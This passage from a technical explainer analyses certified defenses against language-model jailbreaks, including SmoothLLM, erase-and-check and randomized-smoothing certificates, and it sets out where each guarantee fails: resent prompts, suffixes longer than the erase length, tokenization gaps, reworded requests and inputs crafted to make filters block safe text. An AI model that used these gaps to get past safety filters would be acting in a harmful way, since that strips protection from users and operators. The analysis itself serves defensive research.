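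It is more than enough by SmoothLLM's formula. At least six of the 24 picks land in the suffix 97.8 percent of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9 percent. Because of the tie rule, two copies would stop the attack 99.5 percent of the time, and ten copies would stop it more than 99.99 percent of the time.

These figures are suspicious, and the likely problem is how ε is estimated. The voting formula requires the probability that a particular suffix survives, but the fitted curve averages over many suffixes. After six changes, that average is 4.4 percent. This could mean that every suffix survives 4.4 percent of the time, in which case a vote over ten copies would defeat all of them. It could also mean that 4.4 percent of the suffixes survive nearly every time. Those suffixes would win the vote no matter how many copies SmoothLLM made, and an attacker would only have to find one.

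The curve also starts at about 31 percent for zero changes, which suggests that most of the 500 attack prompts failed even when intact. If so, the share of successful prompts that still worked after six changes would be closer to 14 percent. The definition also covers changes to the request, but the measurements cover only changes to the suffix.

The same target can be unreachable with a different perturbation. The curve for patches on Llama 2 declines more slowly and flattens out at 4.3 percent, so getting below 5 percent takes 28 changed characters, but a patch in the case study is only 24 characters long. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example for patches instead uses k = 10 and ε = 0.10. They also find that the curve for PAIR, which uses fluent rewording, generally declines more slowly than the curve for GCG and levels off higher, so PAIR requires a larger k or ε.

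Even a perfect estimate for each suffix would describe only the attacks in the sample. The curve summarizes what GCG produced against an undefended model, and a search that rewarded suffixes for surviving random character changes could produce a different curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who cannot see SmoothLLM's random choices or adjust the suffix to them during a query. They add that the parameters are specific to each pairing of model and attack, and that anyone deploying the method would have to fit them again. Their method uses measurements of known attacks to forecast how the vote will go. The forecast is useful for choosing N and q, but it gives no lower bound on worst-case robustness, because the worst case may be an attack that nobody has measured.

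### A guarantee per query

Both versions of the certificate describe a single query. SmoothLLM makes new random copies each time, so an attacker who sends the same prompt again gets a fresh chance. If the attack succeeds with probability p on each try, it succeeds at least once in n independent tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a defense fails 1 percent of the time, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once reaches 50 percent after 69 tries and about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100) after 100. If the defense only just meets the case study's 95 percent target, that chance reaches 50 percent after 14 tries and 99.4 percent after 100.

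An operator could make the random changes depend on the prompt, so that repeating a prompt produces the same copies, but an attacker could still get a new draw by altering a single character. Suspending accounts after several suspicious prompts would do more, if the attacker can't easily open new ones. Without a limit on attempts, the failure rate per query has to be very low. Keeping the attacker's total chance of success over 100 tries below 1 percent requires a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 10,000 per query. In the table above, with ten copies and q = 5 percent, SmoothLLM meets that standard if k is 3, but its failure rate is more than 100 times too high if k is 4.

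## How does erase-and-check work, and what does its guarantee cover?

The certificate for erase-and-check applies to any added text, as long as the attacker adds no more than a fixed number of tokens and leaves the original request intact. Unlike SmoothLLM's certificate, it does not require the suffix to be fragile. Kumar and colleagues released the method in September 2023, the same month as RA-LLM, and presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024.

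### Deleting tokens and checking what remains

To use erase-and-check, the defender needs a safety filter and chooses a maximum erase length, d. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and on every version of it left after deleting up to d tokens in a set pattern. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt instead of passing it to the chatbot.

Suppose that each word is one token, the request is "Tell me how to steal a car", and the attacker appends the meaningless words "vex lantern oblique". With d = 5 and deletions from the end, the filter checks six texts:

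| Tokens deleted | Text the filter checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tell me how to steal a car vex lantern oblique |
| 1 | Tell me how to steal a car vex lantern |
| 2 | Tell me how to steal a car vex |
| 3 | Tell me how to steal a car |
| 4 | Tell me how to steal a |
| 5 | Tell me how to steal |

The attacker's added words may cause the filter to misclassify the first three texts, but the fourth contains only the request. If the filter labels that request harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt. The defender doesn't know where the request ends, so the procedure has to try every cut length up to d.

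### Three threat models

Kumar and colleagues define three threat models, each broader than the one before, and match the pattern of deletions to each.

In suffix mode, the attacker adds up to d tokens after the request, as GCG does. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end, as in the table.

In insertion mode, the attacker adds one block of up to d consecutive tokens anywhere in the request, as in "Tell me how vex lantern oblique to steal a car". Erase-and-check deletes each block of up to d tokens, one at a time. Kumar and colleagues also describe a version for several separate blocks, which deletes every combination of that many blocks.

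In infusion mode, the attacker scatters up to d tokens through the request, as in "Tell vex me how to lantern steal a oblique car". Erase-and-check tries deleting every possible set of up to d tokens. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that works this way, but included the mode to show that the method can handle new threat models. Each broader mode needs many more checks, which limits how large d can be in practice.

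### The proof

If the attacker adds at most d tokens in the permitted pattern, one of the deletions removes exactly those tokens and leaves the original request. The filter checks that request, so if the filter flags it, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt.

Theorem 1 in the paper puts this as an inequality for suffixes:

E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[is-harmful(P)], for every α of at most d tokens.

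Here P is a request drawn from a collection of harmful requests, α is the added text, and is-harmful is the filter. Each function equals 1 if it labels the text harmful and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the collection and over any randomness in the filter. In other words, the share of attacked requests that erase-and-check catches is at least as large as the share of plain requests that the filter catches. The same argument works for insertion and infusion.

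The attacker may know the whole procedure, including the filter and the value of d, and may tailor α to each request. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. Erase-and-check covers all of them with 21 runs of the filter.

Repeated attempts also matter less than they do against SmoothLLM. If the filter always gives the same text the same label and flags the plain request as harmful, no suffix within the limit will get the request through, however many the attacker tries. If the filter's answers vary from run to run, the theorem bounds only the probability of detection, and resending a prompt gives the attacker another chance.

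The guarantee has a practical gap because it is stated in terms of tokens, while users type characters. If an attacker adds "pet" directly after "steal a car", and the tokenizer treats "carpet" as one token, the defender cannot delete "pet" alone. Erasing the last token turns "steal a carpet" into "steal a", so the filter never checks the original request. It might still flag one of the prompts it does check, but the proof no longer applies. Deleting characters instead of tokens would close this gap but require more checks.

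### Why one hit beats a majority

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote because an image classifier has to resist changes in every direction, from "dog" to "wolf" as well as from "wolf" to "dog". Kumar and colleagues defend only against attacks that make harmful prompts look safe, not against attacks that make safe prompts look harmful. Erase-and-check can therefore label a prompt harmful if the filter flags any one of the versions it checks.

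To measure the benefit, they considered a version of erase-and-check in suffix mode that rejects a prompt only if the filter flags a majority of the texts it checks. This version tries every deletion instead of a random sample, so sampling error does not weaken its certificate. Let s be the number of texts that the filter flags when it checks the plain request and its d remainders. Theorem 2 shows that the longest suffix a majority vote could certify has at most

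min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋)

tokens, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down.

The filter checks d + 1 texts, and any text that still contains part of an attacker's suffix may fool it. With d = 20 there are 21 texts, and an 11-token suffix can corrupt 11 of them, which is a majority. The single-hit rule needs only one uncorrupted text, so it covers suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

The first term reflects how quickly a request loses its meaning as words are removed. In the example above, the filter might flag "Tell me how to steal a car", "Tell me how to steal a" and "Tell me how to steal", but not "Tell me how to" or anything shorter. Then s is 3, and Theorem 2 allows a suffix of at most two tokens.

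Even that limit overstates what the majority vote can certify. With d = 5, if the filter flags only three of the six texts, there is no majority, and the vote lets the plain request through even without an attack. With d = 20, the filter would have to flag at least 11 of the 21 texts. The harmful requests in AdvBench average 16 tokens, so ten deletions leave only about six, often too few to show what the user wants. Kumar and colleagues computed the limit for 50 AdvBench requests and found that erase-and-check certified far more of them at useful suffix lengths.

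### Tests with two filters

Kumar and colleagues built their first filter by instructing Llama 2 to answer "harmful" or "not harmful" to each text. Any reply without a phrase such as "not harmful" counts as a flag. They also instructed the model to answer "not harmful" if the text is unclear or incomplete, which matters because most remainders are fragments. This filter flagged 92 percent of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Llama 2's answers vary from run to run, so this figure is an average over 60,000 draws from those requests.

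By Theorem 1, 92 percent is also the certified accuracy, the share of harmful requests that erase-and-check is guaranteed to catch under any attack within the threat model. Obtaining this figure doesn't require running an attack. It is the same for all three modes and every value of d, so a larger d does not appear to hurt performance on harmful prompts. However, it increases running time and worsens how the system treats safe prompts.

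The team had ChatGPT write 520 safe prompts, such as requests to describe the life of Marie Curie or explain how solar energy works. In suffix mode with the Llama 2 filter, erase-and-check passed at least 94 percent of them at every erase length up to 30 tokens. Accuracy fell faster in insertion mode, where the team used 100 safe prompts and stopped at an erase length of 12 tokens. In infusion mode, accuracy fell only slightly, but the team used just 30 prompts and deleted no more than three tokens, because the number of possible sets of tokens to delete grows quickly.

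The second filter was DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. Kumar and colleagues trained it on 400 harmful and 400 safe prompts and kept 120 of each for testing. To train the filter to classify fragments of safe prompts as safe, they also added shortened versions of the safe prompts, made with the same deletion pattern as the mode being tested. They did not do the same for harmful prompts, because a fragment of a harmful request may be harmless. The added fragments made the safe class much larger, so they rebalanced the training by repeating harmful examples and weighting the classes differently.

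DistilBERT flagged all 120 harmful test prompts, so its certified accuracy was 100 percent. With this filter, erase-and-check passed 98 percent of safe prompts in suffix mode at d = 20. In insertion mode, it passed about 99 percent or more at every erase length up to 30, or roughly one false alarm in 120 prompts. Insertion mode is harder, and it probably scored higher by chance, since the gap is only one or two prompts and the team trained a separate filter for each mode.

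All of these prompts were short. The safe ones averaged about 15 tokens and the longest had 33, so deleting 20 tokens from the end of a typical prompt would leave nothing. Raising d from 20 to 30 in suffix mode added hardly any checks for most of the safe prompts, so the stable accuracy over that range is not surprising. The tests show little about how often erase-and-check would reject a long email or a page of code.

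### What 100 percent certified accuracy means

Certified accuracy on harmful requests equals the filter's accuracy on those requests before any attack. The theorem guarantees the same accuracy on attacked prompts, but no higher. A filter that flagged every text would therefore have a certified accuracy of 100 percent, even though it would make the chatbot useless.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same objection to certificates in general. They imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same probability, 0.75. Randomized smoothing would certify all its answers, though most could be wrong, because a certificate shows only that a decision is stable. Erase-and-check's certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore informative only alongside its accuracy on safe prompts, and only if both sets of prompts resemble what users send.

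The filter's perfect score on the 120 harmful test prompts may not carry over to other harmful requests. Those prompts and the 400 training prompts both came from AdvBench, which contains requests that differ little from one another. For example, Kumar and colleagues print one request for a bomb-making tutorial and another for a bomb-making guide. The safe prompts all came from ChatGPT and mostly ask for explanations of school subjects. A filter could separate the two groups by topic or phrasing and still do badly on a harmful request written in another style. Sampling error is a smaller concern, but a filter that misses one in 40 requests like those in the test set would have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score on 120.

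The certificate also does not cover the 8 percent of plain harmful requests that the Llama 2 filter misses, though the chatbot may still refuse them.

### Attacks outside the threat model

The proof requires the attacked prompt to contain the original request word for word. GCG meets this condition because it only appends tokens. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, misspells one of its words, or writes it in a code or another language, because deleting tokens can't restore the original words. It also doesn't apply when a request is split across several messages and the defender checks each message separately.

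When an attacker rewords the harmful request itself, erase-and-check still runs the filter as usual, and the filter may detect the reworded request. But the protection then depends on the filter's own accuracy, as it would without any deletions. Kumar and colleagues list certificates that cover changes to the request itself as future work.

The guarantee also covers only added text of up to d tokens. An attacker who knows that d is 20 can add 21 tokens. Erasing 20 of them leaves the request and one added token, which may or may not fool the filter. Coverage also depends on where the text is added. Suffix mode does not cover text placed before the request, and insertion mode with a single block does not cover text on both sides of it. The version for several blocks does, but the team tested it only with two blocks of up to six tokens each.

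Many handwritten jailbreaks exceed all of these limits. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, averaging about 400 tokens, and tried them on six open models. Attacks succeeded 13.33 percent of the time without a defense and 13.16 percent with erase-and-check in suffix mode, whether it erased 10, 30 or 50 percent of the prompt. They explain that the harmful intent was spread throughout the text, so erasing part of it never left a plain harmful request.

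Their explanation fits the theorem, but parts of the data are odd. Three models that refused every prompt without the defense gave harmful answers with it, one of them to 11 percent of the prompts. Erase-and-check can only reject prompts, so it cannot cause new jailbreaks if it passes the rest on unchanged. Random variation in the models' answers or a difference in how the team implemented the defense may explain these results. Either would make the nearly equal averages less precise than they appear.

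### False alarms

The single-hit rule that strengthens the certificate also means that one mistake by the filter is enough to reject a safe prompt. In insertion mode with d = 20, a 35-token prompt has 510 possible deletions, which makes 511 checks with the prompt itself. If the filter wrongly flags a safe text 0.1 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

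1 − 0.999⁵¹¹ ≈ 0.40.

With 511 checks per prompt, a filter that is right 99.9 percent of the time would reject 40 percent of harmless prompts. In suffix mode, the filter would make only 21 checks and reject about 2 percent. To keep false alarms at 1 percent over 511 checks, the filter's error rate would have to be about 1 in 51,000.

False alarms become more likely as the prompt gets longer. A safe prompt of 400 tokens would need 7,811 checks in insertion mode, and the same 0.1 percent error rate would make a false alarm almost certain.

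Errors are not independent in practice, because the remainders overlap heavily. A filter that correctly passes a question about Marie Curie will probably also pass it with one word missing. A 15-token prompt has 121 checks in insertion mode if d is 15 or more, so independent errors at 0.1 percent would produce false alarms on 11 percent of such prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured less than 1 percent with DistilBERT, which shows how much the overlap and the special training can help. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defenses, also reports no substantial rise in refusals on 100 harmless requests.

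Better filters can't remove all of erase-and-check's false alarms, because the guarantee must hold for a harmful request with any short addition, even one that makes the request harmless. Suppose a user asks, "Tell me how to steal a car in a video game". Deleting the last four words leaves a request that a good filter should flag, so erase-and-check rejects the question. In insertion mode, it also rejects "Tell me how not to poison my dog", because deleting "not" leaves a harmful request.

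Kumar and colleagues rely on the observation that parts of safe prompts are usually safe too. This is true of questions about solar energy or Halloween, but less often of questions about crime prevention, medicine or fiction. The same cases cause problems for the training method. If the question about the video game were in the safe training set, its shortened form, "Tell me how to steal a car", would enter the training data labeled safe. The filter would then learn to pass a request it should flag, which would lower the certified accuracy.

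The certificate also doesn't protect safe prompts from an attacker who wants the filter to reject them. Kumar and colleagues write that such an attack "makes little sense in practice", since users have no reason to get their own requests refused, but the attacker may be someone other than the user. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes an attacker who denies users service by tampering with the template that a program wraps around their requests. In the paper's tests, an attacker who knew the internals of Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter, made it block more than 97 percent of safe requests by inserting about 30 characters of innocuous-looking text.

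Zhang and colleagues did not test erase-and-check, but with the same filter it would be at least as vulnerable as the filter alone. It always checks the full prompt, so it rejects everything the filter would reject. It also gives the attacker more chances, because an insertion that fails to trigger the filter on the full prompt may still trigger it on one of the shortened versions.

### Faster versions without the guarantee

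Checking every remainder is slow, particularly in the broader modes. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose three shortcuts, RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC, which search for a harmful remainder without checking every one. They tested the shortcuts with the DistilBERT filter against a version of GCG that searches for suffixes that make this filter label harmful prompts safe. With no deletions, 20-token suffixes from this attack succeeded every time.

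RandEC checks the full prompt and a random sample of the remainders. In suffix mode with d = 20 and a 20 percent sample, it checks four of the 20 remainders. It detected more than 90 percent of the attacked prompts in this setting. If the filter flagged only the remainder that equals the plain request, four random picks would include it just 20 percent of the time. A 90 percent detection rate implies that the filter flags at least eight or nine of the 20 remainders of a typical attacked prompt. Most of those still contain part of the suffix, so GCG suffixes evidently stop working after losing some of their tokens.

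RandEC therefore relies on adversarial suffixes being fragile, as SmoothLLM does. An attacker could search for a 20-token suffix that fools the filter at every length from 1 to 20 tokens. Full erase-and-check would still catch this prompt if the filter flags the plain request, because it also checks the prompt with the whole suffix erased. RandEC would skip that check four times in five, and the attacker could resend the prompt after a failure.

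GreedyEC deletes one token at a time, choosing the token whose removal most increases the filter's score for "harmful". GradEC gives each token a weight between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept) and uses the filter's gradients to adjust all the weights at once toward a harmful verdict, with a small penalty for deleting tokens. After each adjustment, it rounds the weights to 0 or 1 and runs the filter on the remaining text. GradEC detected more than 90 percent of the attacked prompts within six rounds, and it passed more than 98 percent of safe prompts.

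Neither GreedyEC nor GradEC has a certificate, because neither is guaranteed to try the deletion that recovers the original request. GreedyEC can remove a word of the request early and never restore it, and GradEC can settle on weights that leave some of the attack in place. Both also follow scores or gradients that depend partly on the attacker's text, so an attacker who knows this can look for added tokens that fool the filter on the full prompt and also steer the search away from the original request.

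## Can a smoothed system be certified without assumptions about the attack?

Erase-and-check covers only text that the attacker adds, while randomized smoothing can also cover changes to the request itself. The defender must assume a limit d on how many tokens the attacker alters, and the certificate then holds whatever those tokens become. Several groups have computed such certificates for language models since 2025. The certified values of d are small, about two tokens at best for changes anywhere in a prompt. The certificates apply to short labels such as "harmful" rather than to the text a chatbot writes.

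### Bounding the effect of d altered tokens

The defender chooses how to perturb prompts at random. A safety filter checks many perturbed copies of each prompt, and the system rejects the prompt if the filter flags at least a share τ of them. To certify a harmful prompt, the defender measures the flagged share for the unattacked prompt, then bounds how much an attacker could lower it by altering d tokens.

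The calculation is simplest for masking. Suppose the system masks each token independently with probability β. The masks cover all d altered tokens with probability β^d. When they do, nothing of the attack is visible, and the copy is one that the original prompt could equally have produced. In the other 1 − β^d of cases, the worst possibility is that the filter flags every copy of the original prompt and no copy of the attacked one. So if the filter flags a share p of the original's copies,

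share flagged under attack ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

If p = 0.95, β = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, five altered tokens can lower the share by at most 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, which leaves 0.54, so the system still rejects the prompt. Six could lower it to 0.48, which is below τ, so the certified radius is five tokens.

This argument doesn't depend on how the attacker found the new tokens. Zeng and colleagues applied the same reasoning to masked film reviews instead of prompts, using a majority vote instead of a threshold. Like other certificates for substitutions, this one doesn't cover inserted words, because each insertion moves every later token one place.

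### What heavy masking does to the filter

The example needs a filter that flags 95 percent of copies after they lose nine tokens in ten. An average AdvBench request has 16 tokens, so a typical copy would keep fewer than two, and 18.5 percent of copies would be blank. To reach 95 percent, the filter would have to flag blank text, so it would also flag the blank copies of harmless prompts.

Chen and colleagues derive a general limit of this kind. In each of 50 AdvBench requests, they marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would leave nothing harmful. These sets averaged about three tokens. If all three are masked in a copy, a filter that judges only the visible text should not flag it. At a masking rate of β, this happens in β³ of the copies, so the filter can flag at most 1 − β³ of all copies, or 27 percent at β = 0.9.

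No masking rate can certify a request with three critical tokens against even one altered token at a threshold of one half. A single altered token can lower the share by 1 − β, leaving a guaranteed share of at most β − β³, which never exceeds 0.39.

Measurements on real filters are also discouraging. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced random tokens in the text given to LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that reads text and images together. Its accuracy fell from 100 percent to 76 percent when they replaced a tenth of the tokens, to 32 percent at a quarter and to 4 percent at a half.

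### Estimating the share from samples

As with images, the defender has to estimate p by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound instead of the observed share. This is safe because a smaller p never gives a larger radius.

If a filter flags 95 of 100 copies, the 99 percent confidence bound is about 0.874, and the example's radius drops from five tokens to four. If it flags 950 of 1,000, the bound is about 0.93 and the radius returns to five. The certificate has at most a 1 percent chance of relying on an overestimate of p. This limit applies to each prompt separately, so a few certificates in a batch of hundreds may be wrong.

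### The worst case as a knapsack problem

Masking is easy to analyze because each copy shows either some of the altered tokens or none. Other perturbations are harder to analyze. Chen and colleagues treat them all as versions of the knapsack problem, a classic problem of choosing which items to pack. They build on earlier work that solved the same problem with likelihood ratios.

Each item is a possible copy z. Its weight is the probability that the original prompt produces z, and its cost is the probability that the attacked prompt does. The defender knows that the filter flags copies with a total weight of p but doesn't know which ones. The worst filter consistent with that knowledge flags the copies that are least likely to appear under attack:

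minimize Σ f(z) · P(z | attacked), subject to Σ f(z) · P(z | original) = p and 0 ≤ f(z) ≤ 1,

where f(z) is the filter's score for copy z. Scores between 0 and 1 are allowed, so this is a fractional knapsack, and a simple greedy procedure solves it exactly. It sorts the copies by cost divided by weight, takes the cheapest first and stops when the weight reaches p, if necessary partway through an item.

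With masking, the copies fall into two groups. Those that show at least one of the original tokens at an altered position have total probability 1 − β^d under the original prompt and zero under the attacked prompt, which can never produce them. Every other copy is equally likely under both prompts. The procedure takes the first group, then fills the remaining p − (1 − β^d) from the second, and this remainder is the masking bound. With Gaussian noise, the procedure reproduces the image certificate of Cohen and colleagues. In each case the solution is itself a possible filter, so nobody can prove a better bound from p alone.

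A filter that answers only yes or no can't flag a fraction of a copy. The problem is then a 0-1 knapsack, in which each item is either included whole or left out, and its bound is at least as good as the fractional knapsack's and sometimes better. Chen and colleagues give an exact algorithm for it, but the algorithm has to go through every possible copy one by one, and a 16-token prompt has about 10⁷⁵ of them when the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. They did not run it, and all of their reported radii come from the fractional version, where copies with the same value-to-weight ratio can be grouped.

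### Masking compared with random replacement

A kernel is the rule that generates the noise, and the paper calls masking the absorbing kernel. Its other main kernel, the uniform kernel, has probability β of replacing a token with another drawn at random from the vocabulary.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the attacker alters one token. Nine in ten copies of the original prompt still contain the original token there. The attacked prompt can never produce such a copy under masking, but under random replacement it can if the noise happens to restore the original token, which has a chance of about 1 in 500,000. Every copy the original prompt can produce therefore has a nonzero probability under the attacked prompt, which makes the bound slightly better than with masking.

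For d altered tokens, the price of a copy depends on two counts: i, the number of altered positions where the copy differs from the original prompt, and j, the number where it differs from the attacked one. With V tokens in the vocabulary and a = β/(V − 1), the copies in group (i, j) have a total weight of

C(d, i) · C(i, d − j) · (V − 2)^(i + j − d) · a^i · (1 − β)^(d − i),

and each costs (a/(1 − β))^(j − i) times its weight. For two altered tokens there are only six groups to sort, however long the prompt is.

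Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same p and any β up to 1 − 1/V, random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking. The advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows and is tiny for a real vocabulary. In twelve comparisons at equal p, the two radii differed once. In practice the two methods use different values of p, because a second model tries to repair each copy before the filter sees it, and repair is easier when the gaps are marked. The proof still holds with this step, because the repairing model and the filter together count as one filter.

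### A threshold of 1 in 22,000

With masking at β = 0.1, even a filter that flags every copy of the original prompt is guaranteed to flag only a 0.1 share of copies after one token is altered, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three, so a threshold of one half would certify nothing. By contrast, with Gaussian noise on images, a share of 0.6 was enough to certify a small radius.

Chen and colleagues therefore set τ to 0.000046, so the system rejects a prompt if the filter flags as few as 1 in 22,000 of its copies. This is similar to erase-and-check, which rejects a prompt after a single flag. They chose the value by testing harmless chat questions from the benchmark MTBench, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. When the filter flagged none of a question's copies, the 99 percent upper bound on its flagging rate was 0.000046. Since they set the threshold on these same questions, the test does not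 measure how many false alarms the system would raise on other questions.

The radii depend heavily on the threshold τ. For three of the filters, the average radius under masking was 1.64 tokens at the chosen τ, 0.89 at 1 percent, and zero at 10 percent. A tiny threshold also makes the certificate hard to use. If an attack pushes the share of flagged copies down to exactly the chosen τ, the system has to check about 100,000 copies to have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one flag.

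### Two tokens anywhere in the prompt

The filters were general language models with instructions to answer "Safe" or "Unsafe", and to answer "Safe" if the text was unclear. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, Chen and colleagues drew a million noisy copies at β = 0.1 and used a 99 percent confidence bound. These are the average certified radii when the attacker may alter any part of the request:

| Filter | Tokens, masking | Tokens, random replacement | Characters, SmoothLLM noise |
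|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.25 |
| Llama 2 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 | 3.84 |

The last column counts characters, so even the GPT-4o figure amounts to about one short word. Chen and colleagues obtained that figure by treating each character as a token and replacing each one at random with probability β. Their bound doesn't need the k-unstable assumption because it is calculated from how often the filter flags altered copies of the particular request. But the bound applies to a filter that rejects a prompt if about one in 22,000 copies is flagged, not to SmoothLLM's majority vote on the chatbot's answers.

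A radius of two is close to the most that an accurate filter can achieve on average. If removing three tokens makes a request harmless, a filter that is always right must stop flagging it at that point, so its radius on that request is at most two. Based on the markings of Chen and colleagues, this limit averages 2.12 tokens, and the GPT-4o filter nearly reaches it. When GPT-4o repaired masked text for the Llama 3 filter, the average radius was 2.76, which is above the limit, because GPT-4o guessed a harmful request from the context even when the critical words were gone. This enlarges the certificate but makes the filter less accurate, because it flags text that is no longer harmful.

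More noise lowered the radius, as the limit on masking suggests. With the Llama 3 filter and masking, the radius fell from 1.82 tokens at β = 0.1 to 0.94 at β = 0.5 and 0.12 at β = 0.9. Longer prompts raised the radius only if they repeated the same content. When Chen and colleagues wrote each request five times, the radius at β = 0.25 rose from 1.44 to 6.84 tokens. Few natural prompts state a harmful request five times, and an attacker would have to alter about 15 tokens to remove the harm from one that did.

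### The padded region behind the figure of 6.41

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment to represent suffix attacks. They kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed and appended 20 repetitions of a padding string. They then applied noise at β = 0.25 to everything after the tenth token, including the rest of the request, because a real defender can't tell where a suffix begins. The average radius for the Llama 3 filter with random replacement was 6.41 tokens.

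The figure means that an attacker could replace about six of the tokens after the tenth and the system would still reject the prompt. It does not guarantee that the system withstands every appended six-token suffix, because appending text makes the prompt longer. The certificate would also cover such suffixes if the defender padded every prompt to a fixed total length, so that each added token replaced a padding token. Delattre and colleagues set up their system this way.

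The fixed opening makes harmful requests much easier for the filter to detect. In a request of average length, 16 tokens, ten are always legible, and they often contain most of what makes the request harmful. The filter therefore flags nearly every copy, and the radius depends mainly on β. The right-hand column below gives the largest radius that the masking bound allows at this threshold if the filter flags all of a million copies.

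| β | Average radius, masking | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.87 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6.57 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 12.35 | 14 |

The certificate for changes anywhere in the prompt covers a tenth of a 20-token GCG suffix, and the one for the padded region covers less than a third. To cover 20 tokens at this threshold, β would have to be at least 0.61. At β = 1 the paper lists the radius as infinite, because the noise removes everything after the tenth token and the attacker's text never reaches the filter. The noise also removes anything else the user wrote there, so the filter would share erase-and-check's problem with additions that make a request harmless, such as "Do not answer this" in Chen and colleagues' example.

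If an attack only appends text, erase-and-check already covers 20 tokens. Smoothing adds protection against changes inside the request, but only for about two tokens.

### Why the certificate stops at the filter

Chen and colleagues describe two ways to certify the chatbot itself. One is to prove that its answer will not begin with "Sure", since many automated attacks aim for that opening. The other is to pass the chatbot's answers to a judge and prove that the share of harmless ones stays above a threshold. They expect certifying answers to be difficult in practice, and their experiments cover only filters.

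Under the masking bound, a tiny threshold is tolerable for an alarm, because one justified flag among thousands of copies is enough to reject a prompt. It is useless for answers, because a proof that at least 1 answer in 22,000 will be harmless protects nobody. A useful guarantee would need the share of harmless answers to be close to 1, but a single altered token can reduce the guaranteed share to β. β would therefore have to be close to 1, and the chatbot would then see almost none of the question.

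### Three certificates published in 2026

Three papers extend the approach. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces random words with synonyms and certifies a chatbot model's answers on tasks with short answers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) trains a model to refuse harmful requests when it can see only part of them. Delattre and colleagues (May 2026) certify a filter against an attacker who changes a text and an image at once.

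| Work | Object of the certificate | Changes it covers | Reported average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5's class label or final answer to a math problem | Word substitutions | 1.58 words (film reviews), 3.51 (news), 1.16 (math) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama 3's decision to refuse or comply | Token substitutions in the user's message | 14.6 tokens against GCG, with 70 percent of tokens visible |
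| Delattre and colleagues | LLaVA-Guard's "Unsafe" label | Appended tokens together with a changed image | 3.07 tokens |

### CluCERT

Wang and colleagues come closest to certifying a generated answer, but only because sentiment labels, news topics and math answers are short enough to compare and count. Their certificates don't cover harmful requests. Their abstract mentions jailbreak defense, but the attacks in the experiments alter words in reviews and news items.

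CluCERT first uses a language model to pick out the most important words in a text and discards the rest. It then makes 1,000 copies with words replaced by random synonyms, groups them by meaning, keeps the largest group and takes a majority vote on the model's answers. RanMASK, the masking method of Zeng and colleagues, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 words on the same three tasks.

The certificate is weaker than the one for masking because its proof includes an extra factor. If a text has n words, of which s stay unchanged in each copy, the paper bounds the effect of d substitutions on any answer's share of the vote by

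γ · (1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)), with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 1, this is the usual masking bound. In the paper's example of a five-word text with three words kept, one substitution can then shift the vote by 0.6. The top answer would need a lead of more than 1.2, which is impossible, so the radius is zero. With γ = 0.5, a lead of more than 0.6 is enough. The paper describes γ as the stability of the synonym step and makes it an input to the certification algorithm. But a model whose answer changed whenever the attacker's word appeared would shift the vote by the full amount, so any γ below 1 is an assumption about the model.

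Even γ = 1 may be too generous, because a synonym of the attacker's word still carries some of its meaning into the copy, while a mask hides the word completely. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, so one substitution by the attacker in the original text can count as several if it leads the language model to select different words.

### Noise-augmented alignment

Cheng and colleagues target jailbreaks directly. Their system hides a random selection of the tokens in the user's message but leaves the operator's instructions and the chat template intact, since a user can't alter those. Llama 3 either refuses or complies with each masked version, and the system takes the majority result. Because an ordinary model handles masked prompts poorly, they first fine-tune it on prompts with random tokens hidden. The certificate covers only the decision to refuse, not the content of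 any answer.

The paper's own proof doesn't support its claimed radius of 14.6 tokens, which would be a major advance if correct. Let ρ be the probability that the visible tokens include none of the r altered ones. The theorem as printed certifies a refusal if its lead in the vote exceeds 1 − 2ρ, but the proof requires a lead of more than 2 − 2ρ.

The printed theorem can't be right. Suppose 70 percent of the tokens stay visible, the attacker alters one, and the model complies only when it sees that token. The token is visible in 70 percent of the copies, so the majority complies and the attack succeeds. Here ρ is 0.3 and the original lead is 1, which easily meets the printed theorem's requirement of 0.4. The condition from the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4, but a lead can't exceed 1, so at this setting the system can't certify a prompt against even one altered token. The certified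 radius is also zero when half of the tokens are visible, at most one when 30 percent are, and at most six when 10 percent are.

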